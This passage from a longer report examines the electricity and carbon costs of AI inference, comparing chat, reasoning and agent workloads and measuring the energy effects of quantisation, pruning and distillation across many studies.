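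Most carbon accounts, including Morrison and colleagues', count this work as training because its purpose is to build a model. That makes sense for calculating a new model's footprint. For reducing energy use, the type of computation matters more, because any method that lowers the energy needed to run a model can also lower the energy used in parts of training. Agents that help a developer's own staff write code or run experiments are similarly hard to classify. They run just as they do for a paying customer, but the developer may record their energy use as research.

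### Text chat is too small to explain the build-out

If inference does use more than half of AI's electricity, ordinary chat isn't the reason. The IEA calculated how much electricity the world would use if people sent 10 billion AI queries a day, about as many as all daily internet searches and four times ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025. It allowed 1 Wh per query, roughly three times the averages that companies had disclosed, to make room for some heavier requests:

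10 billion queries × 1 Wh × 365 days ≈ 3.6 TWh a year

This is less than 1% of the 485 TWh that data centres of all kinds used in 2025, and is equivalent to a constant load of about 0.4 gigawatts (GW). The leading AI companies are each trying to secure tens of gigawatts of new capacity, and the IEA reasons that most of it must be for something else, such as training, images and video, agents, or business uses that don't appear in public figures. None of the companies that publish energy per query has disclosed how it will divide its capacity.

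OpenAI's own figures show the same gap. ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day, at 0.34 Wh each, need an average of about 35 megawatts. The data centres that OpenAI rents had a capacity of 600 megawatts at the end of 2024 and 1,900 at the end of 2025, according to figures reproduced by Epoch AI. Short chats would fill 2 to 6% of that capacity, yet inference took 26% of the computing budget in 2024. Much of the difference probably comes from heavier requests, software that calls the models directly, and servers that OpenAI keeps ready for busy periods.

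AI used between 93 and about 150 TWh of electricity in 2025. The lower figure is UNU-INWEH's, and the upper is the most that the IEA's projection for AI-focused data centres implies. For inference to account for half of AI's electricity use at 10 billion queries a day, the average query would have to use 13 to 21 Wh. This is far more than a chat query needs, but within the range of reasoning models and agents.

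### Reasoning models and agents

The IEA used a Hugging Face benchmark of open models to compare the energy use of several kinds of text task. The results vary by a factor of a thousand.

| Task | GPU energy | How the figure was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Short text, 70-billion-parameter model, reasoning off | 0.05 Wh | Measurement |
| Short text, 235-billion-parameter model that uses only some parameters at a time | 0.31 Wh | Measurement |
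| Agent task, 70-billion-parameter model, reasoning off | 1.14 Wh | Estimate |
| Short text, 70-billion-parameter model, reasoning on | 7.6 Wh | Measurement |
| Agent task, 70-billion-parameter model, reasoning on | 50 Wh | Estimate |

In the benchmark, turning on reasoning raised the same model's energy use about 150-fold. The increase would be smaller in a busy commercial service, because the benchmark is designed to compare models under identical conditions, not to reproduce an efficient service. When Oviedo and colleagues simulated long reasoning answers under heavier load, energy use rose about thirteenfold.

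The two agent figures are weaker evidence because the IEA assumed that an agent calls the model four to six times in sequence and scaled up the measured energy in proportion to the number of tokens. Real agents may make hundreds of calls, and Bahi's figure of 150 Wh for a coding task suggests that 50 Wh isn't an upper limit. All five figures cover only the GPUs. Applying Google's ratio of total to chip energy would raise the 50 Wh to about 85 Wh.

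Some systems answer a question by writing several complete answers and choosing the most common one. *Sample Count Is Not Enough* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) measured the energy this takes for two small models solving grade-school maths problems. Going from one answer to eight raised accuracy from 81.4% to 89.8% for Phi-3-mini and from 51.4% to 69.8% for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the GPU wrote all eight answers at once, energy per problem rose only from 0.18 to 0.36 Wh for Phi-3-mini and from 0.17 to 0.27 Wh for Qwen. Writing them one after another used 4.6 to 4.9 times as much energy as writing them together.

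Generating eight answers in parallel took less than about twice the energy of generating one, but this energy saving relies on spare capacity. The test GPU handled one problem at a time, so the extra answers used parts of the chip that would otherwise have been idle. On a busy commercial server, they would displace other customers' requests and the saving would shrink. Agents benefit less from parallel generation because each step usually depends on the result of the previous one, but a service can still process different customers' agents together.

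Even a small share of agent tasks can substantially raise total energy use. If 99% of requests are short chats at 0.31 Wh and 1% are agent tasks at 50 Wh, the agents use 62% of the energy and the average request uses 2.6 times as much as a chat. Agents also make energy use less dependent on the number of users because, as the IEA points out, an agent can keep working when nobody is waiting for it, while a person can read only so many chatbot answers in a day.

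Even so, agents are unlikely to have filled the gap that chat leaves in 2025. At 85 Wh per task, inference would have needed 1.5 to 2.4 billion agent tasks a day to use half of AI's electricity, nearly as many as the messages sent to ChatGPT. Recommendation systems and other established uses must have accounted for much of inference's share that year. Agent use has grown rapidly in 2026, especially for coding, which should push the balance further towards inference. The shift may be smaller than the number of agent tasks suggests, because developers also use energy to train agents by having them attempt long tasks repeatedly.

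## Does quantisation reduce the energy of inference?

Quantisation saves energy when many requests share a chip and the software uses the chip's low-precision circuits. In those conditions, moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers cuts GPU energy per token by roughly 10 to 30%, usually with little loss of accuracy. On a lightly loaded chip, the same change often increases energy use. Models with 4-bit weights need even less energy for the same computation, but they make more mistakes on long tasks, and the extra work this causes can use more energy than the lower precision saves.

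### How a weight becomes a smaller number

Most of a model's parameters are weights, the numbers that multiply its inputs, and developers usually release them in a 16-bit format. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, 8 bits 256 and 4 bits only 16, so quantisation has to move every weight to a point on a much coarser grid. The simplest method handles the weights in blocks:

1. Find the largest weight in the block, ignoring minus signs, and divide it by the largest whole number the format allows (127 for 8 bits, 7 for 4 bits). The result is the block's scale.
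2. Divide each weight by the scale, round to the nearest whole number and store that number.
3. When the model runs, multiply the stored number by the scale to recover an approximate weight.

For a block whose largest weight is 0.70, the scale is 0.0055 at 8 bits and 0.10 at 4 bits:

| Original weight | Stored at 8 bits | Recovered | Stored at 4 bits | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 127 | 0.700 | 7 | 0.70 |
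| −0.33 | −60 | −0.331 | −3 | −0.30 |
| 0.12 | 22 | 0.121 | 1 | 0.10 |
| −0.04 | −7 | −0.039 | 0 | 0.00 |

Rounding can change a weight by up to half the scale, which is about 0.003 at 8 bits and 0.05 at 4 bits. In this block, 4-bit rounding reduces the smallest weight to zero. An unusually large weight raises the scale, which increases the possible rounding error for every other weight in the block. Adding a weight of 2.8 would raise the 4-bit scale to 0.40, and both 0.12 and −0.04 would round to zero.

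To limit rounding error, quantisation software often gives each group of 32 to 128 weights its own scale. Some methods also use sample text to reduce the error's effect on the model's output. GPTQ, which *Towards Green AI* covers, rounds one group of weights, works out how this changes the layer's output, and adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded to compensate. AWQ finds the roughly 1% of weight channels that matter most to the output and scales them up before rounding, so their rounding error is proportionally smaller.

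The scales take up space too. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, report that a common 8-bit format really uses 8.5 bits per weight, because every 32 weights share a 16-bit scale. Their 4-bit file used 4.88 bits, partly because it keeps some of the more sensitive weights at 6 bits. At those rates, a model with 70 billion parameters needs this much memory:

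| Format | Nominal size | Size with scales and exceptions | H100 GPUs (80 GB) needed for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 140 GB | 140 GB | 2 |
| 8-bit | 70 GB | 74 GB | 1, almost full |
| 4-bit | 35 GB | 43 GB | 1 |

A server also needs memory for the key-value cache, which grows with the number of requests and the length of each one, so an operator serving many users would want a second GPU for the 8-bit version.

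### Storing small numbers and computing with them

Many quantised models use less memory without reducing the energy used for arithmetic. In weight-only quantisation, the chip reads the 4-bit or 8-bit weights from memory and converts them to 16 bits before multiplying. Rounding the activations as well, which are the intermediate values that pass between a model's layers, lets the chip multiply in 8 bits throughout.

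Quantisation works well only if the hardware supports the format. Nvidia's H100 has circuits for 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) and for 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), which have finer steps near zero, where most weights lie. The newer B200 adds a 4-bit floating-point format, FP4. Some developers now release models directly in FP8. Mistral AI did so with Devstral Small 2, a coding model, and published no 16-bit original.

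### Why smaller numbers should save energy

Low precision can save energy by reducing the amount of data the chip moves or the energy its arithmetic uses. How much each saving matters depends on what limits the chip's speed. Work is memory-bound when the chip can calculate faster than memory can deliver the numbers, and compute-bound when the arithmetic is slower.

Decoding for a single user is strongly memory-bound, because the chip uses each weight it fetches for only one multiplication. *Any-Rate* (2026) estimates that arithmetic uses at most 0.6% of the energy per token in this case, even including unpacking the weights. Energy would then be proportional to the number of bits the chip reads, so 4-bit weights would use about a quarter of the energy of 16-bit ones.

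Processing a long prompt (prefill) is usually compute-bound, so any energy saving there has to come from arithmetic that uses less energy. Large batches make generating the output (decode) more compute-bound too.

Smaller models also need fewer chips. In *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025) measured how spreading a model over several GPUs affects its energy use. Running Llama 3.1 8B on two GPUs instead of one made it faster but raised the energy for the same work by 29%, and running it on four raised the energy by 55%. They didn't test quantisation, but if it lets a model fit on one chip instead of two, the operator can avoid that extra energy use.

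Savings calculated from memory traffic can therefore be very large. *The 1/W Law* (2026), a theoretical model of GPU efficiency, estimates that FP8 halves the time H100s need to read the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, from 6.72 to 3.36 milliseconds, and roughly doubles the tokens produced per watt. The estimated gain is smaller for mixture-of-experts models, which already read fewer weights because they use only some of their parameters for each token.

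Quantisation can save less energy than the theory predicts. An idle H100 still draws around 120 W, so reading weights faster saves little energy if the chip then waits for its next instruction. Unpacking compressed weights also adds small steps with gaps between them. Memory delivers data in fixed chunks of 32 to 64 bytes, so 4-bit weights don't always cut memory traffic to a quarter of that for 16-bit weights. The estimate in *Any-Rate* covers memory access and arithmetic but not idle power.

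### A test of five number formats

In *Understanding Efficiency*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) measured these effects on an H100. They ran seven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in one 32-bit, two 16-bit, one 8-bit and one 4-bit format. The prompts ranged from 200 to 4,000 tokens and the answers were mostly 10 to 300 tokens. They repeated every request ten times. They measured prefill by stopping after the first token, then subtracted it from a full run to get decode.

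In prefill, the larger models used as little as a quarter of the energy in 16-bit or 8-bit formats that they used in 32-bit. They also ran up to ten times faster, but the chip drew more power, so energy use fell by less than the running time. The smallest models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, saved little or no energy because their prefill was still memory-bound at these prompt lengths. Some used slightly more energy in 16-bit than in 32-bit.

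Decoding used almost the same amount of energy at 16-bit as at 32-bit precision, even though the chip had half as much data to move. The 4-bit models used about as much energy as the 32-bit ones, and the 8-bit models often used two to three times more. Delavande and colleagues attribute this to the unpacking steps and to the idle power the chip draws between them.

The result is a useful warning, but it is weak evidence about large commercial services. The 8-bit and 4-bit models ran through bitsandbytes, a library that unpacks weights as the model runs. Its 8-bit format also calculates unusually large values separately in 16 bits, which adds steps. The formats were compared without batching, when decode is most memory-bound, and the same paper reports that batching lowers decode energy per token.

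The fourfold prefill saving is also less relevant than it looks, because it is measured against a 32-bit baseline that commercial services have little reason to use. The 16-bit formats were among those that gave this saving, so an operator who already uses 16-bit numbers has most of the benefit before any quantisation.

### Why other tests disagree

*Towards Green AI* compared ten quantisation methods on four types of GPU and found bitsandbytes 8-bit among the best performers. It used as little as a quarter of the energy of 32-bit on tasks with very short answers, but the advantage shrank as answers grew longer. The short-answer result partly agrees with Delavande and colleagues, because a one-token answer is nearly all prefill.

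It is still unclear why 8-bit did so badly in one study's decode tests and fairly well on longer answers in the other. One possible reason is that many of the thesis's results come from the A6000, an older workstation GPU. Each calculation takes longer on a slower chip, so the fixed overhead of unpacking may matter less, but neither study tested this. The thesis also used a 32-bit baseline, so its fourfold figure has the same weakness.

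Tests on complete applications have given mixed results:

- In *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026), which covers automated program repair, every quantisation setting raised energy use. The worst, a 3-bit one, raised it by up to 1,524%. Energy followed running time almost exactly, which suggests that slow software caused the increase.
- In *Green LLM Techniques in Action* (2026), a study of an industrial application, 8-bit quantisation didn't lower energy use.
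- On a small edge device, according to *Sustainable LLM Inference for Edge AI* (2025), quantisation saved 52% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 54% for a Qwen model with half a billion.

The result for edge devices is closest to the theory. These small devices have slow memory and usually serve one person, so reading fewer bits can shorten inference considerably.

### FP8 on production software

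The best evidence for commercial services comes from *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which compared FP8 and 16-bit versions of the same models on H100 GPUs. The models ran on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and the researchers measured the GPUs' energy per token once each server had reached a steady load.

| Requests processed together | Comparisons in which FP8 used less energy | Range of change in energy | Median change |
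|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0 of 7 | +13% to +56% | +30% |
| 17 to 64 | 6 of 13 | −12% to +32% | +1% |
| 65 to 256 | 11 of 12 | −29% to 0% | −11% |

FP8 adds work because the chip has to round the activations, convert results back and apply the scales. When the chip processes few requests at once, this overhead is large relative to the main calculation, and the faster 8-bit circuits are idle much of the time. Larger batches keep the circuits busy, so the saving outweighs the overhead. Qwen 3 Coder 480B, a large coding model, still used more energy in FP8 at every batch size, because a limitation in vLLM forced the FP8 version to divide its work less evenly among the GPUs.

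Whether FP8 saves a company energy depends on its batch size, which companies rarely publish. Jegham and colleagues assumed batches of eight when they estimated the energy use of commercial models, and at that size FP8 would waste energy. Chung and colleagues ran much larger batches on a single B200 with a 32-billion-parameter model, handling up to 512 chats at once, or 128 requests when the model wrote out long reasoning.

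Comparing the formats at equal batch sizes probably understates the benefit, since smaller weights leave memory for more requests. In the same study, a 120-billion-parameter model on one H100 could handle only 64 requests at once. With the extra memory of a second H100, it could handle 2,048, and the lowest achievable energy per token fell by 68%. Quantisation can free memory without adding a chip, though not always enough to increase the batch size that much.

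Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TokenPowerBench*, found a larger saving for Llama 3 405B. FP8 used about 30% less energy per token than 16-bit under light, medium and heavy loads, with no noticeable loss of accuracy on their prompts. Under the heaviest load, the energy per batch fell from 45 to 32 kilojoules and the speed rose from 48 to 63 tokens a second. Both speeds are very slow for a model whose 16-bit version needs at least nine of their GPUs. A well-run service would produce far more tokens from the same hardware, so the 30% saving may not apply there.

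Some published figures suggest much larger energy savings from quantisation. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) lists 3.5 joules per token for models of about 65 billion parameters in 16-bit and 1.2 joules in INT4, a reduction of two-thirds. The two values come from separate studies with different software and workloads, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the number format.

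The saving also depends on the kind of request. Requests with long prompts and short answers use more of their energy in prefill, where lower-precision arithmetic helps most. In the Microsoft Azure records that Fernandez and colleagues used, the median coding request had 1,930 input tokens and 8 output tokens, and the median chat had 928 and 41. Reasoning models use more of their energy in decode, where quantisation saves energy only with large batches.

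### Four-bit weights and the cost of mistakes

Quantised models often score close to the originals on accuracy tests. *Towards Green AI* found negligible losses for the best 8-bit methods, and cites a survey of 11 model families in which 4-bit weights generally reduced accuracy only slightly. Larger models lost less accuracy at low precision than small ones.

The harm from quantisation is clearer on longer tasks. Abkin and colleagues cite earlier work in which 4-bit quantisation lowered accuracy by 10 to 15% on agent tasks such as simulated science experiments and text games. In their own tests of single agents on 29 coding and data tasks, 4-bit models used on average 6 to 16% less energy per token than 8-bit models, but on some tasks they used more energy in total. The median increase on those tasks was 66%, and in the worst case the 4-bit model used 3.5 times as much energy as the 8-bit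 model.

The reason is simple arithmetic:

*energy per completed task ≈ energy per token × tokens per completed task*

In one test, agents wrote a database query to summarise sales. The 4-bit model used 14% less energy per token, so about 16% more tokens (1 ÷ 0.86 = 1.16) would have cancelled the saving, but it used 59% more tokens. After a small adjustment for the energy used outside the model, the task took 29% more energy with the 4-bit model, even though both versions succeeded every time.

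In *Understanding the Energy Cost of Quantized Agents on Shared GPUs*, Abkin, Flesher and colleagues (2026) ran several agents at once on vLLM. They compared 16-bit models, models with 8-bit weights and activations, and models with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. They checked automatically whether each attempt succeeded and included the energy of failed attempts in the total. The results below are for four agents sharing an A100 GPU with enough memory for all their requests.

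| Model | Measure | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 1.1 (24 billion parameters) | Tasks completed, of 96 | 50 | 48 | 40 |
| | Energy per completed task | 31.4 Wh | 24.8 Wh | 36.8 Wh |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Tasks completed, of 176 | 113 | 124 | 96 |
| | Energy per completed task | 11.5 Wh | 9.1 Wh | 13.4 Wh |

For both models, 8-bit used 21% less energy per completed task than 16-bit, and 4-bit used 17% more. The 8-bit saving for Devstral is within the range of chance variation, but the gap of almost 50% between 8-bit and 4-bit is not.

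To find the cause, the team replayed recorded requests so that each version produced exactly the same tokens. The 4-bit version then used 10 to 25% less energy than the 8-bit one. In live runs, the 4-bit agents lost this advantage because they did more work and finished fewer tasks. Devstral's 4-bit agent wrote almost twice as many tokens as its 8-bit one. In one pair of attempts, both versions sent a badly formed request to a data tool. The 8-bit agent corrected it and finished in 395 tokens. The 4-bit agent repeated the invalid request until it reached its 250-turn limit, writing 17,735 tokens without completing the task.

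Four-bit weights did much better where memory was scarce. On an A100 with 40 GB of memory instead of 80, Devstral's 8-bit version left so little room for the cache that the server kept interrupting and restarting requests. The 4-bit version used 54% less energy per completed task with four agents and 37% less with 16. When the researchers limited its cache to the size available to the 8-bit version, its energy per task with 16 agents rose by 34%, so the freed memory accounted for much of the benefit.

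These experiments used mid-sized models and small sets of tasks, and larger models may lose less quality at 4 bits. Formats such as FP4 could also behave differently, because they use 4 bits for arithmetic as well as storage. Even so, energy per token is a poor guide to choosing a 4-bit model for agents. On the 80 GB card, the version with the lowest energy per token used 46% more energy per completed task than the best option that met the service's requirements.

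### The saving in grams of carbon

For a short chat, the carbon saved is small. Oviedo and colleagues' median query uses 0.31 Wh, including the energy used by the GPUs, the rest of the server and the data centre. Chung and colleagues measured only GPU energy, but they also found that FP8 reduced the time per token by a median of 11% in large batches, so the energy used by the surrounding equipment should fall by a similar proportion. The table applies Chung and colleagues' median and largest savings to the 0.31 Wh query.

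| Saving from FP8 | Energy saved per query | At 345 g per kWh (Google's grids) | At 22 g per kWh (France) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.034 Wh | 0.012 g | 0.0007 g |
| 29% | 0.090 Wh | 0.031 g | 0.002 g |

Each query also occupies the hardware for less time, which slightly reduces its share of manufacturing emissions.

Only operators who still run their models in 16-bit can make this saving. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per Gemini prompt, for example, already includes any gain from quantisation. As more developers release models in FP8, further energy savings from quantisation must come mainly from 4-bit formats. For agents, these are also the formats whose loss of quality is most likely to cancel the saving.

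## Do pruning and distillation save carbon once their own cost is counted?

Pruning and distillation can save carbon if the smaller model does work that a larger one would otherwise have done. Compressing a model takes far less energy than training one from scratch, and the energy saved by running the smaller model can offset it after between tens of thousands and about 20 million answers. Lost quality is the larger problem, because a small model that often fails can use more energy per completed task than the model it replaced.

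### Why it matters where the zeros are

Unstructured pruning sets a model's least important weights to zero, wherever they are. Structured pruning removes whole parts, such as layers, neurons or attention heads (the units that compute how each token relates to the others).

A GPU multiplies large tables of weights at once, so scattered zeros save nothing by themselves. If unstructured pruning sets half the weights in a 4,096-by-4,096 table to zero, the chip still fetches and multiplies all 16.8 million. If structured pruning removes half the columns instead, the chip fetches and multiplies only 8.4 million, and the smaller model runs on ordinary software.

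Software can skip scattered zeros by storing only the remaining weights, but it must also record where each one belongs. If a weight takes 16 bits and its position another 16, a table that is half zeros needs as much memory in this form as it did in full. According to *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), most GPU software for such tables suits scientific problems in which nearly all the numbers are zero. A newer program, Flash-LLM, reduces memory traffic by loading the weights in compressed form. It doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because it restores the zeros in small blocks on the chip and multiplies those blocks with the ordinary circuits.

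A compromise called 2:4 sparsity sets exactly two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, so the positions of the remaining weights take little space to store and chip designers can build circuits that skip the zeros. *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports that some chips from Nvidia, AMD and Meta support it, but that accuracy drops noticeably unless developers retrain the model at length. On an Nvidia A100, *D²Prune* (2026) measured the pruned layers running about 1.3 times as fast, which cuts their running time by less than a quarter even though half their weights are zero.

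### What pruning does to quality

Wanda and SparseGPT are the best-known methods for setting some of a language model's weights to zero. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of the inputs it acts on, then zeroes the weights with the lowest scores. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the removed ones. Both need only a small sample of text and no retraining.

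LLM-Pruner is a structured pruning method that removes linked groups of neurons and attention heads. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that a model pruned with LLM-Pruner kept 95% of its performance after losing 20% of its parameters, with about three hours of retraining. Nvidia made its Minitron models by cutting a model's depth or width and then distilling the original into the smaller model.

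*UniComp* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested several of these methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of the original model's scores that each pruned version kept.

| Method | What it removes | Knowledge kept | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | Half the weights, scattered | 84% | 40% |
| SparseGPT | Half the weights, scattered | 86% | 48% |
| SparseGPT | Half the weights, in the 2:4 pattern | 68% | 30% |
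| Minitron | Half the depth, then distillation | 92% | 47% |
| Minitron | Half the width, then distillation | 95% | 61% |

The knowledge tests are multiple-choice, a format many pruning papers rely on. On a set of school maths problems, the original model solved 77%, the Wanda version 19% and the narrower Minitron 52%. Choosing sample text suited to reasoning improved the pruned models' reasoning scores by up to half, but 4-bit quantisation still did much better, keeping 81 to 87% of the original reasoning performance.

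### The energy that pruned models use

Pruning papers usually report parameter counts, accuracy or speed, and the few energy measurements are hard to interpret. *F-WANDA* (Mishra, 2026) measured the energy use of four versions of Llama 2 7B on an H100, each with half its weights zeroed by a different method. All four used 40 joules per token. The paper gives no figure for the unpruned model, so it doesn't show whether pruning saves energy when the model is run.

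The evidence for structured pruning comes from speed tests. In *LILA* (2026), removing neurons at a 25% pruning rate raised the speed of Llama 2 7B from 25.6 to 34.0 tokens a second on one A100. If the chip's power stayed the same, energy per token fell by a quarter, in line with the reduction in weights. Llama 2 13B became 1.64 times as fast, more than the reduction in weights can explain, so something else probably slowed the unpruned version. Both tests handled one request at a time, when reading weights from memory affects speed most.

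*Energy-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports an apparent exception to the rule that scattered zeros don't help, with energy-efficiency gains of up to 38% from unstructured pruning of a 32-bit model. A chip may draw slightly less power when it multiplies by zero, and a pruned model may write shorter answers, but neither effect reduces the number of weights the chip reads. The 32-bit starting point also inflates the gain, as it did in some quantisation tests. The result shows savings are possible in a particular set-up, but it isn't a reason to expect them elsewhere.

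Removing whole layers avoids the hardware problem but can damage the model too much. *An exploration of the effect of quantisation on energy consumption* (2024) found layer removal unsuitable for saving energy in StarCoder2, a code-writing model. Von Rad and colleagues found that a shallower Minitron did worse at reasoning than a narrower one.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. In the original form, the student copies the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Its training minimises this quantity:

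*loss = α × CE(correct token, student) + (1 − α) × τ² × KL(teacher, student)*

CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the student gives the correct token a low probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The weight α sets the balance between the two. The temperature τ flattens both sets of probabilities before they are compared, so that less likely tokens count for more. This flattening also shrinks the KL term, and the factor τ² compensates for that.

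The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the correct answer alone. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 8% and "banana" almost nothing, which teaches the student that "Sydney" is a much more reasonable mistake than "banana".

In the form of distillation now common for language models, the teacher generates answers to a large set of prompts, and the student trains on them as if people had written them. Developers can do this even if they can't see the teacher's probabilities or if the teacher divides text into different tokens than the student does. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek made six distilled models this way, fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its reasoning model R1.

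### A measured teacher and its students

*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) gives the most complete energy account. Lambert and Luccioni used the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 as the teacher and smaller models from the same family as students, and ran everything on a single H100. They read the GPU's energy use from its sensor and estimated the CPU's with CodeCarbon's method. For comparison, they fine-tuned each student on the original training answers without a teacher. They measured a student's quality as its score as a share of the teacher's, averaged over five benchmarks.

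| Student | Energy per token in use | Quality, no teacher | Quality, teacher's probabilities | Quality, teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.27 J | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 7 billion | 0.68 J | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 13 billion | 1.44 J | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

If energy rises in proportion to parameters, the teacher would use about 3.5 J per token. The 7-billion-parameter student would then use a fifth of the teacher's energy for about four-fifths of its quality. But most of that quality didn't come from distillation, since students trained without a teacher did better at the two larger sizes and almost as well at the smallest.

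This is a poor result for distillation, but it may not generalise. The maths and code datasets include answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, so the students with "no teacher" may have benefited from a stronger teacher whose energy use the comparison leaves out. The experiments also cover only one family of models and short fine-tuning runs.

Distillation also cost more energy than ordinary fine-tuning:

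| Stage (kWh) | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with no teacher, whole process | 7.0 | 19.5 | 34.6 |
| Teacher writes the answers | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Student trains on them | 5.4 | 16.6 | 28.7 |
| Text distillation, whole process | 16.7 | 28.3 | 40.7 |

The student trained on the teacher's text reached its best result sooner, which saved 0.95 kWh at the smallest size and 4.5 kWh at the largest. The teacher used 10.6 kWh, so one training run doesn't save enough to offset it. Reusing the text would offset the teacher's energy use after about 11 runs with the smallest student, six with the middle one and three with the largest. Storing the teacher's probabilities instead used 11 kWh, which would take between four and ten runs to offset, depending on the student's size.

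### How many answers repay the cost?

Energy spent on compression pays off in use only if the student replaces a larger model. Lambert and Luccioni give the break-even point as:

*tokens needed = extra energy spent on compression ÷ energy saved per token*

A company that replaces the 13-billion-parameter model with the 7-billion-parameter student distilled through text saves 0.76 J per token. The whole distillation process took 28.3 kWh, or 102 million J, so the company recovers that energy after about 134 million tokens, or some 450,000 answers of 300 tokens. A service with 10 million queries a day produces that many answers in about an hour. On an average US grid (429 g of CO2e per kWh), the distillation emits 12 kg of CO2e and each answer saves about 0.03 g.

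Searching for good settings multiplies the energy used. All of Lambert and Luccioni's runs, including repeats and tests of different settings, took about 2,000 GPU-hours, or 1,300 kWh. If a company had to do all that work to produce a single 7-billion-parameter student, the student would have to give about 20 million answers to save that much energy, which would take two days at the same rate. These estimates assume that the smaller model is an acceptable substitute, but the study found no distilled student that matched the quality of a larger model.

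Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, measured carbon emissions directly for machine translation, including a share of those from manufacturing the hardware. They distilled each of two Qwen3 teachers, with 8 and 4 billion parameters, into a 0.6-billion-parameter student. With the larger teacher, text distillation for English to Spanish emitted about 1.1 kg of carbon, 98% of it from running the teacher. Across both teachers and two language pairs, the students had to process 8.7 to 13.2 million tokens to save as much carbon as was emitted in making them.

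The quality gained from those tokens depended on the language. For Icelandic, the student scored 48 on a standard measure of translation quality, against 52 for the teacher and 28 for the same small model before distillation. For Spanish, the student scored 78, the teacher 86 and the small model before distillation 76, so text distillation closed less than a fifth of the gap. Copying the teacher's probabilities closed nearly half of the Spanish gap but emitted slightly more carbon.

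How a service processes requests can change the threshold far more than the compression method does. In the same study, purpose-built translation models with 16 and 65 million parameters offset the footprint of their distillation after 285 million to 3.75 billion tokens when the server batched requests. Serving one sentence at a time lowered the threshold by several orders of magnitude. Batching also reduces the teacher's energy use per token, so each token the student handles saves less. Studies that measure only unbatched use therefore overstate the benefit of distillation for a busy service.

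#### The cost of DeepSeek's distilled models

Distillation takes much more one-time computation when the teacher is large. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) considers distilling R1 into an 8-billion-parameter student, assuming 800,000 samples and about 600 million tokens. It estimates 8.2 × 10²⁰ calculations for running the teacher and 2.9 × 10¹⁹ for training the student, so the teacher accounts for 97% of the total.

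That estimate counts all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters, but R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion for each token. Correcting for this lowers the teacher's computation to about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations, or 60% of the total. But 600 million tokens is only 750 per sample, which is short for a reasoning model, and longer answers would increase the computation in both stages.

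A second estimate uses measured energy. In a benchmark that Oviedo and colleagues cite, R1 used a median of 20.9 Wh per query on recent GPUs. At that rate, generating 800,000 training answers would use about 16,700 kWh and emit 7 tonnes at the world average carbon intensity. If a student model needed a tenth of the teacher's energy per answer, it would have to write about 890,000 answers to save that much energy, and including its own training might raise that to 1.5 million. DeepSeek's first six distilled models shared one set of training answers, so the energy used to generate the set is split among them.

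The largest of those six has 70 billion parameters, a tenth as many as R1, but its energy saving is likely to be much smaller than tenfold. It uses all of its parameters for every token, about twice as many as R1 uses. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran it on eight H100s with one request at a time and recorded 33 J per token. A mixture-of-experts model with 12 billion active parameters used 9.8 J. The R1 student still needs less memory than R1, and so fewer GPUs.

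All these sums also leave out the emissions from the student's original training. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 emitted 52 tonnes, more than four thousand times the 12 kg from distilling it. Distillation emits so little mainly because it starts from a model that someone else has already trained.

#### The cost of pruning

One-shot pruning takes very little energy. Mishra reports 1.8 kilojoules (kJ) for Wanda and 12.6 kJ for SparseGPT on a 7-billion-parameter model, but those figures are too low to be credible. The runs lasted 5 and 35 minutes, so the GPU would have drawn only 6 watts above its idle power. At the H100's full 700 W, they would have used about 0.06 and 0.4 kWh. That is still very little, but unstructured pruning will never make up for it if the pruned model uses no less energy per answer than the original.

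Structured pruning needs retraining. LLM-Pruner's three hours of retraining would use about 2 kWh on a 700 W GPU. If removing 20% of the parameters also saved 20% of the 0.68 J per token that Lambert and Luccioni measured for a 7-billion-parameter model, the pruned model would save that much energy after about 190,000 answers. Searching for the best way to prune can use much more energy. *AgenticPruner* (2026) estimates that four pruning experiments on neural networks in general used 137 kWh and emitted 55 kg of CO2, with fine-tuning taking about two-thirds of the GPU time.

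### Why results from BERT may not carry over

Much of distillation's reputation comes from BERT, a 2018 Google model that classifies text but doesn't write answers. According to *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025), its distilled version, DistilBERT, was 40% smaller and 60% faster and kept 97% of its language understanding. These results may not carry over to generative models, because a classifier reads its input once and returns a label, while a generative model writes hundreds of tokens and each mistake becomes part of the text it works from next.

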